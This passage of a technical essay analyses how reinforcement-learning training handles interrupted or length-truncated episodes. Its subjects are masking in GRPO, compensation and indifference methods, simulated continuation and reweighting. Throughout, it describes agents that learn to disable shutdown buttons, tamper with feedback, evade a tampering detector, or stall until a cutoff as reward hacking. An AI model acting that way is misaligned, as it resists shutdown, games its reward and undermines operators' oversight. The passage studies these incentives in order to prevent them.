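Stops unrelated to the work, such as a crashed server, a lost connection or the end of a shift, come closest to meeting the condition. Even these can introduce a slight bias, because a crash is more likely to hit a long job than a short one. If jobs that go badly also take longer, the ones that finish will be slightly better on average than all the jobs that were started.

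### Three treatments of a length limit

He et al. compared no masking, masking before computing the baseline, and masking after computing it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, on 16 responses per problem, each limited to 8K tokens.

| Treatment | Share of responses cut off | Accuracy on finished responses | Overall accuracy in training |
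|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Mask after the baseline | Between the other two | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Mask before the baseline | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The order of the results fits the formulas. Masking before the baseline follows $p\,\nabla m$, and it raised $m$, the accuracy on finished responses. Masking after the baseline keeps part of the pressure to finish, and its results fell in between. He et al. call the behaviour under masking before the baseline "a form of reward hacking".

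The cut-off share probably rose partly because the model could improve its average by not answering. A lack of pressure to finish doesn't explain the rise by itself. Suppose the model has used most of its budget, and an answer given now would be right with probability $s$. Answering has an expected advantage of $s$ minus the baseline. Running into the limit gives an advantage of 0 if the code masks the response, and minus the baseline if it doesn't.

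Without a mask, answering is better whenever $s$ is above 0, because an unfinished response is never right. With masking after the baseline, answering is better only if $s$ exceeds $p\,m$, the overall accuracy. With masking before the baseline, $s$ must exceed $m$. If 60 per cent of responses finish and 70 per cent of those are right, the two thresholds are 0.42 and 0.70. A model trained with masking before the baseline would then do better by writing until the cut-off than by giving an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

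The problem also reinforces itself under this treatment. As the model stops giving doubtful answers, the accuracy of its finished responses rises, which raises the threshold for answering. With masking after the baseline, more cut-offs lower the overall accuracy and therefore the threshold, which limits the effect. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for all three trends they saw with masking before the baseline.

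The same incentive could be worse for an agent with an operator. A language model can reach a length limit only by using up its whole budget, but an agent whose job is going badly could trigger the mask much sooner by doing something the operator is certain to stop. Training would then reinforce that action relative to finishing the job and failing. No experiment has tested this with an operator.

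Masking did not bring the expected benefit when the token limit was raised. At 32K tokens, where few responses get cut off, all three models reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the model trained without a mask used fewer tokens. He et al. suggest that masking before computing the baseline may have suffered from a shrinking amount of usable data, since it excluded every cut-off response from the update.

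### Masking only some of the responses

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective method, MicroCoder-GRPO, for training models to write code. It masks a response with a set probability $\rho$, and only if the response has reached the maximum length, has not already given an incorrect answer, and is not repeating itself (the last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them). All other responses keep their usual advantage, so a response cut off while repeating itself is still penalised.

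The group average includes all responses, so this is masking after the baseline. Leaving aside the checks for errors and repetition, the average update becomes

$$p\,\nabla m + m(1-\rho\,p)\,\nabla p.$$

The probability $\rho$ controls how much of the avoidance term remains. At $\rho = 0$ all of it remains, and at $\rho = 1$ only the fraction $1-p$ does. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 60 per cent of responses finishing, 82 per cent remains.

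Surprisingly, masking just 30 per cent of the qualifying responses made the model's output grow about as fast as masking all cut-off responses. If the avoidance term were the main limit on length, masking so few responses should have had a much smaller effect. Li, Huang and colleagues also found that with more masking, performance peaked sooner and then declined, while less masking let it improve for longer and reach a higher peak. The selective mask was more stable than no mask or a complete one, and ended with the best performance of the three.

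They also compared their full method with GRPO and a version of *DAPO* on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. All the models in the table trained with a 4K-token limit, and the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Model size and test limit | GRPO | *DAPO* version | MicroCoder-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 4K | 19.3 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 8K | 19.3 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
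| 4 billion parameters, 4K | 35.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, 8K | 36.3 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

Doubling the test limit did not improve the smaller model's score when it was trained with either of the older methods, but it added 0.7 points with MicroCoder-GRPO. That gain is consistent with a model that has not adapted too closely to its training limit. But MicroCoder-GRPO also has its own rule for choosing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the mask.

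### What the mask removes

Whether a mask helps may depend on what kind of response hits the limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of popular training techniques, compares training runs with and without overlong filtering at several limits. It uses two versions of Qwen3-8B, one of them already tuned to follow instructions. Filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens and very little at 20K.

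With a 20K-token limit, the responses that ran over were often repetitive or failed to stop, so filtering mostly discarded text that was of little use for training. A shorter limit cuts off more sound reasoning. This supports the original argument for masking, but only when the limit is short enough to interrupt sound reasoning.

It also bears on the worry that masks let a model ramble without penalty. In the instruction-tuned model, the proportion of overlong responses that were stuck in repetition grew during ordinary training and fell significantly with filtering. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that filtering helps the model learn when to stop. But their measure divides repetitive responses by all overlong ones, so it would also fall if the model began to produce more overlong responses of other kinds. At 20K, the filtered models did tend to write longer responses.

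The benefit at 8K is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that masking at 8K brought no gain. Differences between the starting models may explain part of the discrepancy. Their model averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME problems before training, so masking at 8K discarded much of its most relevant data. They also judged the masks by accuracy at 32K, where a mask has to produce a lasting improvement rather than just a better fit to the training limit.

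### Whether a penalized model recovers

He and colleagues found no permanent damage from penalizing cut-offs, although fear of such damage underlies much of the case for masking under a length limit. In a separate experiment without masks, they trained one model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit for 540 steps, then 16K. The second model's responses grew longer and more accurate as soon as the limit was raised. Within about 500 more steps it caught up with the first, at around 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and the shorter first stage saved roughly 100 hours of training.

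Li, Huang and colleagues found the opposite with code. A tight limit early in training reduced the length and variety of responses, and the effect persisted after they relaxed the limit. The model recovered less when the limit was tighter and lasted longer, to the point where relaxing it made hardly any difference.

The model used by He and colleagues had learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so the limit may only have suppressed a skill that it could recover. The coding models' responses were still getting longer during training, and an early limit may have kept them from learning to use the extra length at all. If this explanation is right, masking is more useful for models like the coding models. A developer who plans to raise the limit later can test this by raising it briefly in a trial run and seeing whether response length and accuracy recover.

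## The case for counterfactual returns, or scoring what would have happened

A developer who scores a stopped episode 0 or masks it is in effect guessing how it would have gone. The developer might prefer to estimate the return it would have earned and train on that estimate.

Suppose an operator steps in at step $T$, when the agent is in state $S_T$. The counterfactual return from an earlier step $t$ is

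$$G^{\mathrm{cf}}_t = G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\tilde G_T,$$

where $G_{t:T}$ counts the rewards up to the stop, and $\tilde G_T$ is the return that the base policy would have earned from $S_T$ onwards if nobody had intervened. Episodes without an interruption keep their ordinary returns.

With the true $\tilde G_T$, every choice before the interruption gets the credit it would have got without one. Choices after the interruption get no credit, because the agent never made them. In the button example, training then pushes towards working, at +0.10. In the example where the operator stops most of a risky shortcut's failures, it pushes away from the shortcut, at −0.30. However, nobody observes $\tilde G_T$.

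### Compensation for being stopped

One approach is to pay the agent for what it loses. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse a version of Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference in a small model. The agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts once more. Without a press, it receives its normal utility $U_N$. After a press, it receives a utility $U_S$ for shutting down, plus a payment

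$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The compensating reward makes the expected score the same with and without a button press, whichever action the agent takes first. In the button example, work scores 1 without a press and 0 with one, so the compensating reward is 1. Work then has an expected score of 1, which is higher than the 0.9 for disabling the button.

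If the compensation is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press. If it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press the button. The margin for error depends on how much reward the agent loses by interfering. In the button example, where disabling the button loses 0.1, the threshold is 0.8, as it was for the critic's value. If disabling it lost only 0.01, the threshold would be 0.98.

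Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make the payment depend on everything that has happened up to the intervention. If the agent's reward changes from $R$ to $R'$ after a history $h$, the agent receives

$$C = V^{*}(R, h) - V(R', \pi_A, h),$$

the best return it could still have expected under the old reward minus the return it now expects under the new one from its own policy $\pi_A$. They prove that the agent then acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ afterwards. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to people who wear them. Giving everybody a wristband earns it 0.99 on average, against about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. The payment cancels the later gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by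 age.

Bootstrapping makes the same kind of payment. If an interruption ends the episode, the agent expects nothing more, so the amount it loses is the value of continuing from $S_T$. Training code can add the critic's estimate of that value, $\gamma V(S_T)$, to the last reward $r$ and treat the episode as over. The last residual is then

$$\big(r + \gamma V(S_T)\big) + 0 - V(S_{T-1}),$$

exactly as in bootstrapping. The critic sets the amount, and an error in its estimate becomes an error in the compensation.

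Safe Sarsa also updates on the action the agent would have taken. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive the correction for Sarsa as $\alpha\gamma\,[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_{t+1},a'_{t+1})]$, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the base policy would have taken and $a'_{t+1}$ is the one that replaced it. Adding this to the ordinary update replaces the value of the forced action with the value of the agent's own choice. For Q-learning the correction is zero, because its target doesn't depend on the next action taken.

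Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent will act as if an event were impossible if it receives the same constant reward whenever the event happens and cannot influence the event's probability. The size of the reward doesn't matter, so a developer could pick any score and give it to every episode that a random server crash cuts off. This doesn't work in the button example, where the agent can change the probability of a stop.

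### What compensation leaves out

If an agent loses nothing by being stopped, it has no incentive to stay easy to stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command takes a little extra effort. If the agent leaves this out, it does worse under $U_S$ after the shutdown button is pressed, but the compensation term rises to make up the difference. The agent therefore won't make even a small effort to keep the shutdown command working.

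The same thing happens in the button example. Suppose testing the button before each job lowers the agent's reward by 0.01. With full compensation, a job scores 0.99 with the test and 1 without it, so training removes the test. Scoring stops as 0 would be worse, since the agent would then benefit from a broken button. But compensation still lets the button decay, and Soares and colleagues think this defect is hard to remove because, before any press, an indifferent agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press the button. A developer could reward the test separately, but would have to decide how large that reward should be. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve shutdown "at all costs" might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

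A second defect comes from conditioning on "no press" in the formula for $f$. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, making the average without a press 10. The agent builds the arm because it would then receive the equivalent of 10 after tails as well.

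This is another form of masking's selection bias. In the shortcut example, a payment based on the runs without a stop would favour the shortcut, as masking does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's payment avoids this bias when the history shows what went wrong. After tails, continuing is worth 0, so the agent gets no compensation and gains nothing from the arm. A critic can avoid the bias only if its input includes the result of the coin flip.

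The agent's incentives also depend on the state from which the developer estimates the lost return. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple scheme that gives the agent the return it would expect from the state where the button is. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state, so the paper suggests giving it the return it would expect if it avoided shutdown. Bootstrapping could fail in a similar way if an operator moves a robot into a corner and the training code uses the critic's value for the corner. The code should instead use the value of the last state before the operator took over.

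Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the compensatory reward is unstable, since an agent would not expect to lose anything by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the compensation. This is unlikely to be a problem in ordinary training, because the compensatory reward is in the developer's code, which the agent cannot access.

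### Letting the agent carry on in a simulation

A simulator can supply the missing rewards without a critic. In *Enter the Matrix*, pressing the button disconnects the agent from its robot and connects it to a virtual copy of the task. The operator can then move the robot to safety while the agent carries on and collects simulated reward.

Returning control of the robot to the agent is harder, because the robot may be far from where the agent was working in the simulation. If the agent had to walk the robot back, it would lose reward and could still learn to avoid the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a copy of the agent that stops learning and walks the robot back while the original stays in the simulation. The original takes over once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has seen.

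The test used tabular Q-learning in a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a task cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around and sometimes pressed a button that made the agent move away from the task cell. The agent could also go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Total reward per trial | Disables the button |
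|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulated continuation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulated continuation, agent walks the robot back itself | 9,758 | No |

The total for simulated continuation includes virtual reward. The robot spent 263 steps away from the task cell, so it did less real work than the total suggests.

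The last row also understates how much the copy matters. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for steps outside the task cell, the agent that had to walk the robot back disabled the button every time, but the agent with the copy did not.

Q-learning probably learned to disable the button because the remote control appeared in the data as something the environment did to the robot rather than as a forced action, so the proof of safe interruptibility did not apply.

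The experiment did not use a policy gradient, but the method should work with one, since simulated rewards can go straight into $\tilde G_T$. Developers would not have to deceive the agent as it runs, because they could save the state at the stop and run the continuation later, for instance on a copy of a coding agent's files. For a model that only writes text, the continuation is just more text. The simulation also gives the agent practice at the steps after the stop, which bootstrapping cannot do.

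The drawback is that the simulation has to be accurate. The agent can learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, or to seek it if the task is easier. A grid is easy to copy, but Riedl and Harrison call for tests in visually complex worlds. They offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

### Counting the episodes that escaped more than once

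A developer without a simulator can use uninterrupted episodes that resemble the interrupted ones. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a study before their outcomes are known. They give extra weight to similar patients who stayed, a method called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

Let $\lambda_t(h_t)$ be the probability that the operator interrupts at step $t$, given the history $h_t$ so far. An episode with history $h$ then escapes interruption with probability

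$$K(h) = \prod_t \big(1 - \lambda_t(h_t)\big).$$

Training drops the interrupted episodes and divides the return of every other episode by $K(h)$. With $c = 1$ for an episode that escapes and 0 for one that does not, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c\,G}{K(h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G],$$

the average return without interruptions. Interruptions make each kind of episode rarer by the factor $K(h)$, and the weight cancels that factor.

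In the button example, half of all work episodes escape interruption, so each of those gets a weight of 2, and work is worth $0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 1$. In the shortcut example, 50 of 100 attempts succeed and the operator stops none of these, so each has a weight of 1. The operator lets 10 of the 50 failed attempts run, so each of those 10 has a weight of 5. The shortcut's average is then $(50 \times 1 + 10 \times 5 \times 0)/100 = 0.5$, which is correct.

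The weights must reflect what happened in each episode. If the developer knows only that 60 per cent of shortcut attempts escape, each attempt gets a weight of 1.67, and the average is 0.83, the same as under a mask. The weights are also wrong if the operator reacts to something the record does not show.

| How training fills the gap | Work (true value 1) | Shortcut (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
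| Score of 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the same plan's finished episodes | 1 | 0.83 |
| True value of the state at the stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights from each plan's overall escape rate | 1 | 0.83 |
| Weights from each episode's history | 1 | 0.5 |

Correct weights also make every action's episodes count in full on average, so subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. Under a mask, it can.

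The weighting fails if the operator stops every failing run, because no failures are left to weight and the formula would divide by zero. The shortcut's sum is still 0.5, but only because failures score 0. Subtracting a baseline reveals the error. Suppose the agent chooses each method half the time and the baseline is 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. The careful method's average advantage is +0.15. The shortcut's should be −0.15, but its failures are missing, so it comes out as $0.5 \times (1 - 0.65) = +0.175$, and training favours the shortcut.

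For the same reason, Orseau and Armstrong keep $\theta_t$, the probability that a press takes effect, below 1. This is practical because developers can set $\theta$ themselves, whereas they seldom know how likely an operator is to press the button. If the record shows every press, an episode in which one press failed gets a weight of $1/(1-\theta)$, and an episode without a press gets a weight of 1. The numbers in the shortcut example would arise if the operator pressed the button in all 50 failing runs and $\theta$ were 0.8.

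A more reliable button makes the estimate noisier. If $\theta$ is 0.99, each episode the button fails to stop gets a weight of 100. On the slow schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove safe for Q-learning, the weight after a million steps is about 14 with $c' = 1$ and about 138 with $c' = 0.1$. The correction relies most on these episodes, which are the most dangerous to collect because an operator tried to stop them and couldn't.

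### Reweighting forced actions

When an interruption forces the agent's actions and the episode continues, the usual correction is importance weighting. Each episode gets the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the action under the base policy, and the denominator is its probability under the interrupted policy. The ratio gives less weight to actions that the interruption made more common and more weight to those it made rarer. $\theta$ must be below 1 here too.

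Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, the operator presses the button at every step, and the base policy would choose the forced action 10 per cent of the time. The forced action then appears with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ and gets a weight of about 0.18. Every other action gets a weight of 2.

These weights average 1, but the variance of their product $w$ grows exponentially with the number of steps. The mean squared weight for one step is about 1.82, so the variance after $n$ steps is about $1.82^n - 1$, or roughly 390 after ten steps and 156,000 after twenty. By a common rule of thumb, 156,000 weighted twenty-step episodes carry about as much information as one episode without interruptions.

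Each reward needs only the weights for the steps up to it, so late takeovers do less damage. Developers can also cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. They can avoid the long product of weights by ending the record at the takeover and bootstrapping there, but the estimate then relies on the critic.

### Changing what the agent is scored on

The missing return matters less if the agent's training doesn't use returns from the episode it has just lived through. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study agents that can tamper with their own feedback. Their method draws two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and a supervisor judges the other, $k$. The policy-gradient version updates the parameters $\theta$ (not the interruption probability of the same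 name) with

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\tilde d$ is the supervisor's approval of $k$ as it reaches the agent, possibly after tampering.

Suppose the executed action $a$ shifts the feedback by the same amount for every query $k$. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the shift is as likely to accompany one query as another, so its average effect on the update is zero and tampering does not reinforce itself. The agent only tries to maximize approval for the current step, so the supervisor has to judge long-term consequences.

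Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback passes through movable blocks, and an agent can tamper with it by pushing them.

| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the executed action | 18 | 13.4 |
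| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent cannot tamper with | 6 | 14.8 |

The experiment did not test decoupled approval on interruptions, but the agent with the detector did face interruptions. The detector reduced the agent's reward when tampering seemed likely and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering passed 0.5. It had caught every episode with tampering by an agent trained without it. The new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes. The agent used deep Q-learning, and because it also faced a reward penalty, the result does not isolate the effect of the interruptions. Still, it is a rare direct observation of an agent learning to hide the behaviour that triggers an interruption.

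Decoupled approval might well remove the incentive to avoid a stop. The reward lost after the stop never enters the update, and any effect of the stop on the supervisor's mood cancels out if it applies equally to all queries. But the supervisor has to recognize that disabling the stop button is worse than working, even when disabling it looks harmless.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the ordinary reward but remove one route by which the agent can raise it. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part $Z$, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. Training scores an action $a$ by the return

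$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

in which the agent takes $a$, but $Z$ develops as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. Whatever $a$ does to $Z$ therefore cannot affect the agent's score.

For interruptions, the result depends on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose $Z$ is the condition of the button, which works by default. Work then scores 0.5 as before. Disabling the button still takes effort but no longer prevents the stop, so it scores $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and training favours work by 0.05. But the warehouse robot would still stay inside, because the stops would still lower its average for going out. To remove that incentive too, the developer would have to hold the operator's decision fixed at "no stop", which is the full counterfactual return again.

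Farquhar and colleagues report two experiments, neither of which involves an interruption. In the first, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly by pushing a person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path. In the second experiment, a simulated recommendation system could gain clicks by changing its users' tastes. The path-specific objective slowed the change without meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to disable a button may still break it by accident.

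Experiments alone cannot determine path-specific effects, except those within a single time step. For the rest, a developer needs a simulator or further assumptions about what would have happened, much as for the counterfactual return.

Another option is to do without a reward in the final stage of training, so that the agent has none to lose if somebody cuts an episode short. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) train an agent on a "parent's" preferences between short clips of its behaviour. They first trained the agent with policy gradients to solve mazes, then tested the method on the off-switch task of Leike and colleagues. In all 100 repetitions, the agent's preferred route after 50 queries to the parent avoided the button that disables the interruption.

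The parent in this test was a program with exact knowledge of the grid, and each clip showed a single step. Frye and Feige also propose lengthening the clips as the agent improves. They prove that, with perfect feedback from a parent who judges by reward, this amounts to value iteration, a standard procedure for finding the policy with the highest return. On the off-switch task, that policy presses the button. So with long clips, the agent would leave the button alone only if the parent objected to seeing it pressed.

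## Why GRPO cannot bootstrap, and what can replace the missing value

Bootstrapping requires the value of the state in which an episode stopped. PPO estimates this value with a critic. GRPO has only the mean reward of the group, which estimates the value of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) studies how training methods divide credit among the steps of a response. It notes that the group average in RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, estimates value "solely for the initial state". GRPO uses the same kind of average and also divides by the standard deviation, which adds no information about later states.

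Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 per cent of its attempts. A response cut off just after the decisive step might have a value of 0.95, because almost any continuation would succeed. Another response, cut off at the same length after building on a mistaken assumption, might have a value of 0.05. The group mean is about 0.6 for both.

An analysis in *PS-PPO* suggests that a response's outcome can often be predicted from its unfinished text. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters answered 500 problems, and 32 continuations were sampled from the halfway point of each answer. For 83 per cent of the originally correct answers, at least 80 per cent of the continuations from halfway were also correct. From three quarters of the way through, the figure was 93 per cent. Most of these problems were fairly easy for the model, so the outcome may be less certain when a response is cut off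 by a length limit.

### Filling in the group mean

A developer might still use the group mean in place of the missing value, which produces a method from the case for masking.

Take a group of $M$ responses of which $K$ finished, and let $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the finished rewards. Give each of the $M-K$ interrupted responses the reward $\bar r$. The mean of the whole group is then

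$$\frac{K\bar r + (M-K)\,\bar r}{M} = \bar r,$$

so every interrupted response sits exactly at the baseline and has an advantage of 0. The interrupted responses add nothing to the sum of squared deviations, which remains $K\sigma^2$, but they do count in the number that divides it. The standard deviation of the group therefore shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{K/M}$, and a finished response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

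$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{K}}.$$

The formula that He and colleagues use for masking before the baseline gives the same response $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$, and gives interrupted responses 0. Filling in the group mean is therefore masking before the baseline, with all the remaining advantages multiplied by the same positive number. (If the code computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator, the factor is $\sqrt{(M-1)/(K-1)}$. Without division by the standard deviation, the two methods are identical.)

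In this example, five responses in a group of eight finished with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the other three were interrupted. For comparison, the last row of the table assumes we know the interrupted responses' chances of success, which are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Reward for the three interrupted responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
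| None (masked before the baseline) | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Mean of the finished responses | +1.03 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Each response's own value | +0.96 | −1.44 | +0.72, 0, −0.72 |

The three values in the last row average 0.6, the same as the finished responses, so the group mean is right on average. But it doesn't distinguish the promising response, which should be reinforced, from the one that was probably going to fail.

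The risky shortcut example confirms the equivalence. If the agent chooses each method half the time, the finished episodes have a mean reward of about 0.81. Assigning this mean to the stopped failures, which make up 40 per cent of shortcut attempts, raises the shortcut's average to about 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the careful method. Masking before the baseline gave the same difference of +0.025, and training moves towards the shortcut.

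Choosing a different constant reward for interrupted responses could change how strongly training favours avoiding or seeking interruption, but it would not help improve the work done before an interruption. In the general formula for the gradient, the term that improves this work is $(1-p)\,\nabla u$, where $p$ is the share of episodes that finish and $u$ is the mean score of the rest. This term is always 0 if every interrupted response gets the same reward, so it requires scores that differ between good and bad unfinished work.

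The group mean also fails when all eight responses hit the limit, because there are no finished responses whose rewards can be averaged. If the finished responses all score the same, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however different the interrupted responses were.

### Finishing the response later

The most direct way to replace a missing reward is to let the response finish and compute its actual reward. Training code saves the unfinished text and resumes it in a later training step. Developers call this a partial rollout. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, which carries unfinished responses forward in a similar way, attributes partial rollouts to the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, who used them to avoid regenerating long responses from scratch.

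A partial rollout turns the interruption into a pause. If the operator in the button example paused the work half the time but always let it finish, the reward for working would stay at 1, so training would favour working. The agent also practises the steps that come after the pause.

Continuing unfinished responses in later steps adds little computation, since the model generates each token only once. The delay is a bigger problem for GRPO than for a method with a critic, because GRPO can't compute its baseline until the whole group has finished. With a window of 8,000 tokens per step and an overall limit of 24,000, the slowest response in a group could take three steps. If the code proceeds with only the finished responses, it temporarily masks the others before computing the baseline, so the baseline comes from the shorter responses.

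A response written over three steps also comes from three versions of the policy. Training has updated the policy twice since it generated the first 8,000 tokens. PPO and GRPO can correct for small changes by comparing each token's probability under the old and new policies, if the code stored the old probabilities. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that methods that reuse older data this way typically have noisier gradients, which can destabilize training.

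Partial rollouts work when the window exists only to keep the hardware busy. They don't remove the final limit, so a response that reaches 24,000 tokens still has no reward. And an operator who stopped an agent for good reason is unlikely to let it resume.

### Sampling several continuations

A developer who doesn't want to resume the response itself can still find out where it was heading. Kazemnejad and colleagues return the unfinished text to the model, let it write several independent continuations, and average their rewards. With $N$ continuations from state $s$, the estimate is

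$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(\eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $R(\eta_k)$ is the reward for the $k$-th completed response. The estimate is unbiased for any $N$, because each continuation is a fair sample of what the policy would have done. More continuations only reduce the noise. For a stopped response with a true value of 0.7, the typical error is about 0.46 with one continuation and 0.15 with nine.

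VinePPO, the resulting training method, replaces PPO's critic with these estimates. It computes one for each reasoning step in each response, using nine continuations by default, and trains only on the original responses. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It was more accurate than PPO and GRPO on each set.

Each training step took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the large one in about two thirds, because both needed far fewer steps. Increasing the number of continuations from one to three, and then to nine, improved accuracy and shortened total training time.

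These experiments studied credit assignment in uninterrupted responses, but they show that the estimates are accurate enough to train on. Handling an interruption requires only one such estimate per stopped response. That estimate can serve as the missing reward in GRPO's group, which gives an approximate version of the last row in the table above.

Even one estimate takes a lot of compute if the response is long. Suppose three of the eight responses in the group were interrupted at 8,000 tokens and each needs another 4,000 on average to finish. Nine continuations of each would take 108,000 tokens, while the original eight responses used at most 64,000. One continuation of each would take only 12,000. A developer with many groups per batch may prefer one continuation, because the noise in the estimate is as likely to raise an interrupted response's value as to lower it.

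The continuations also have to run past the limit that stopped the original response. If the code applied the same limit to them, they would all stop immediately and score 0. A developer can make an exception for a sample of responses if the limit was set to save time, but not if it was set because the hardware has no memory for longer text.

*PS-PPO* describes PPPO (Sun et al., 2025) as training only on the opening of each response and scoring it by the combined rewards of several continuations. An interrupted response is an opening without an ending, so the same calculation would give GRPO the score it lacks for that response.

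### Cutting a response after scoring it

PS-PPO itself looks like another candidate, because it also trains without a critic on shortened responses, and it reweights the remaining tokens so that the average update stays the same. But its algorithm makes the cuts at a different stage:

1. The model writes a group of complete responses.
2. The training code scores them and computes their advantages from the group mean.
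3. The code draws a random cut-off point for each response and makes the reweighted update on the tokens before it.

The code already has the reward when it cuts a response, so the weights only have to make up for the tokens left out of the update. When an operator or a length limit stops a response, the reward doesn't exist yet, and the weights can't supply it.

PS-PPO also needs finished responses to choose where to cut. It compares the next-token probabilities in successful and failed responses to the same prompt and tends to keep the parts where the outcome is still uncertain.

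PS-PPO updates on an average of only 128 tokens per response, which reduces the time for each update by 33 to 45 per cent compared with other critic-free methods. This figure excludes the time the model takes to write the responses, which PS-PPO doesn't shorten.

### Forcing an answer at the cut

Making the model answer as soon as something interrupts it provides a reward with less compute. The code inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its final answer from what it has worked out so far. If the answer is short, this takes little more compute than the original response.

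*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* tested three open models in this situation by recording each model's full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems and cutting it at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its length. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning completed, so a forced answer measures progress to some extent.

On the harder problems, however, cutting the reasoning short often made the final answer much longer, up to ten times as long as after full reasoning. The models carried on reasoning in the answer itself. Also inserting the opening of the required answer format made answers to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming problems, where the models often continued their reasoning in code comments.

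Such long answers undermine the method's main advantage, which is that it needs little compute. They also make the score harder to interpret, because a model that has written another few thousand tokens is no longer answering from the point where it was cut off. Capping the answer's length would solve this but would create a second cut-off, and answers that reached it would have no reward.

Even a brief forced answer only estimates the model's chance of success if it answers now, whereas bootstrapping needs the value of the state, which is the chance of success if the model continues as usual. Suppose a model has set up the right equations but not yet solved them, and would succeed 70 per cent of the time if it continued but 40 per cent if it had to answer immediately. Interruption would then lower the response's average reward by 0.3 if the forced answer were scored, compared with 0.7 if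 the response simply received 0. The smaller penalty still trains the model to avoid being cut off.

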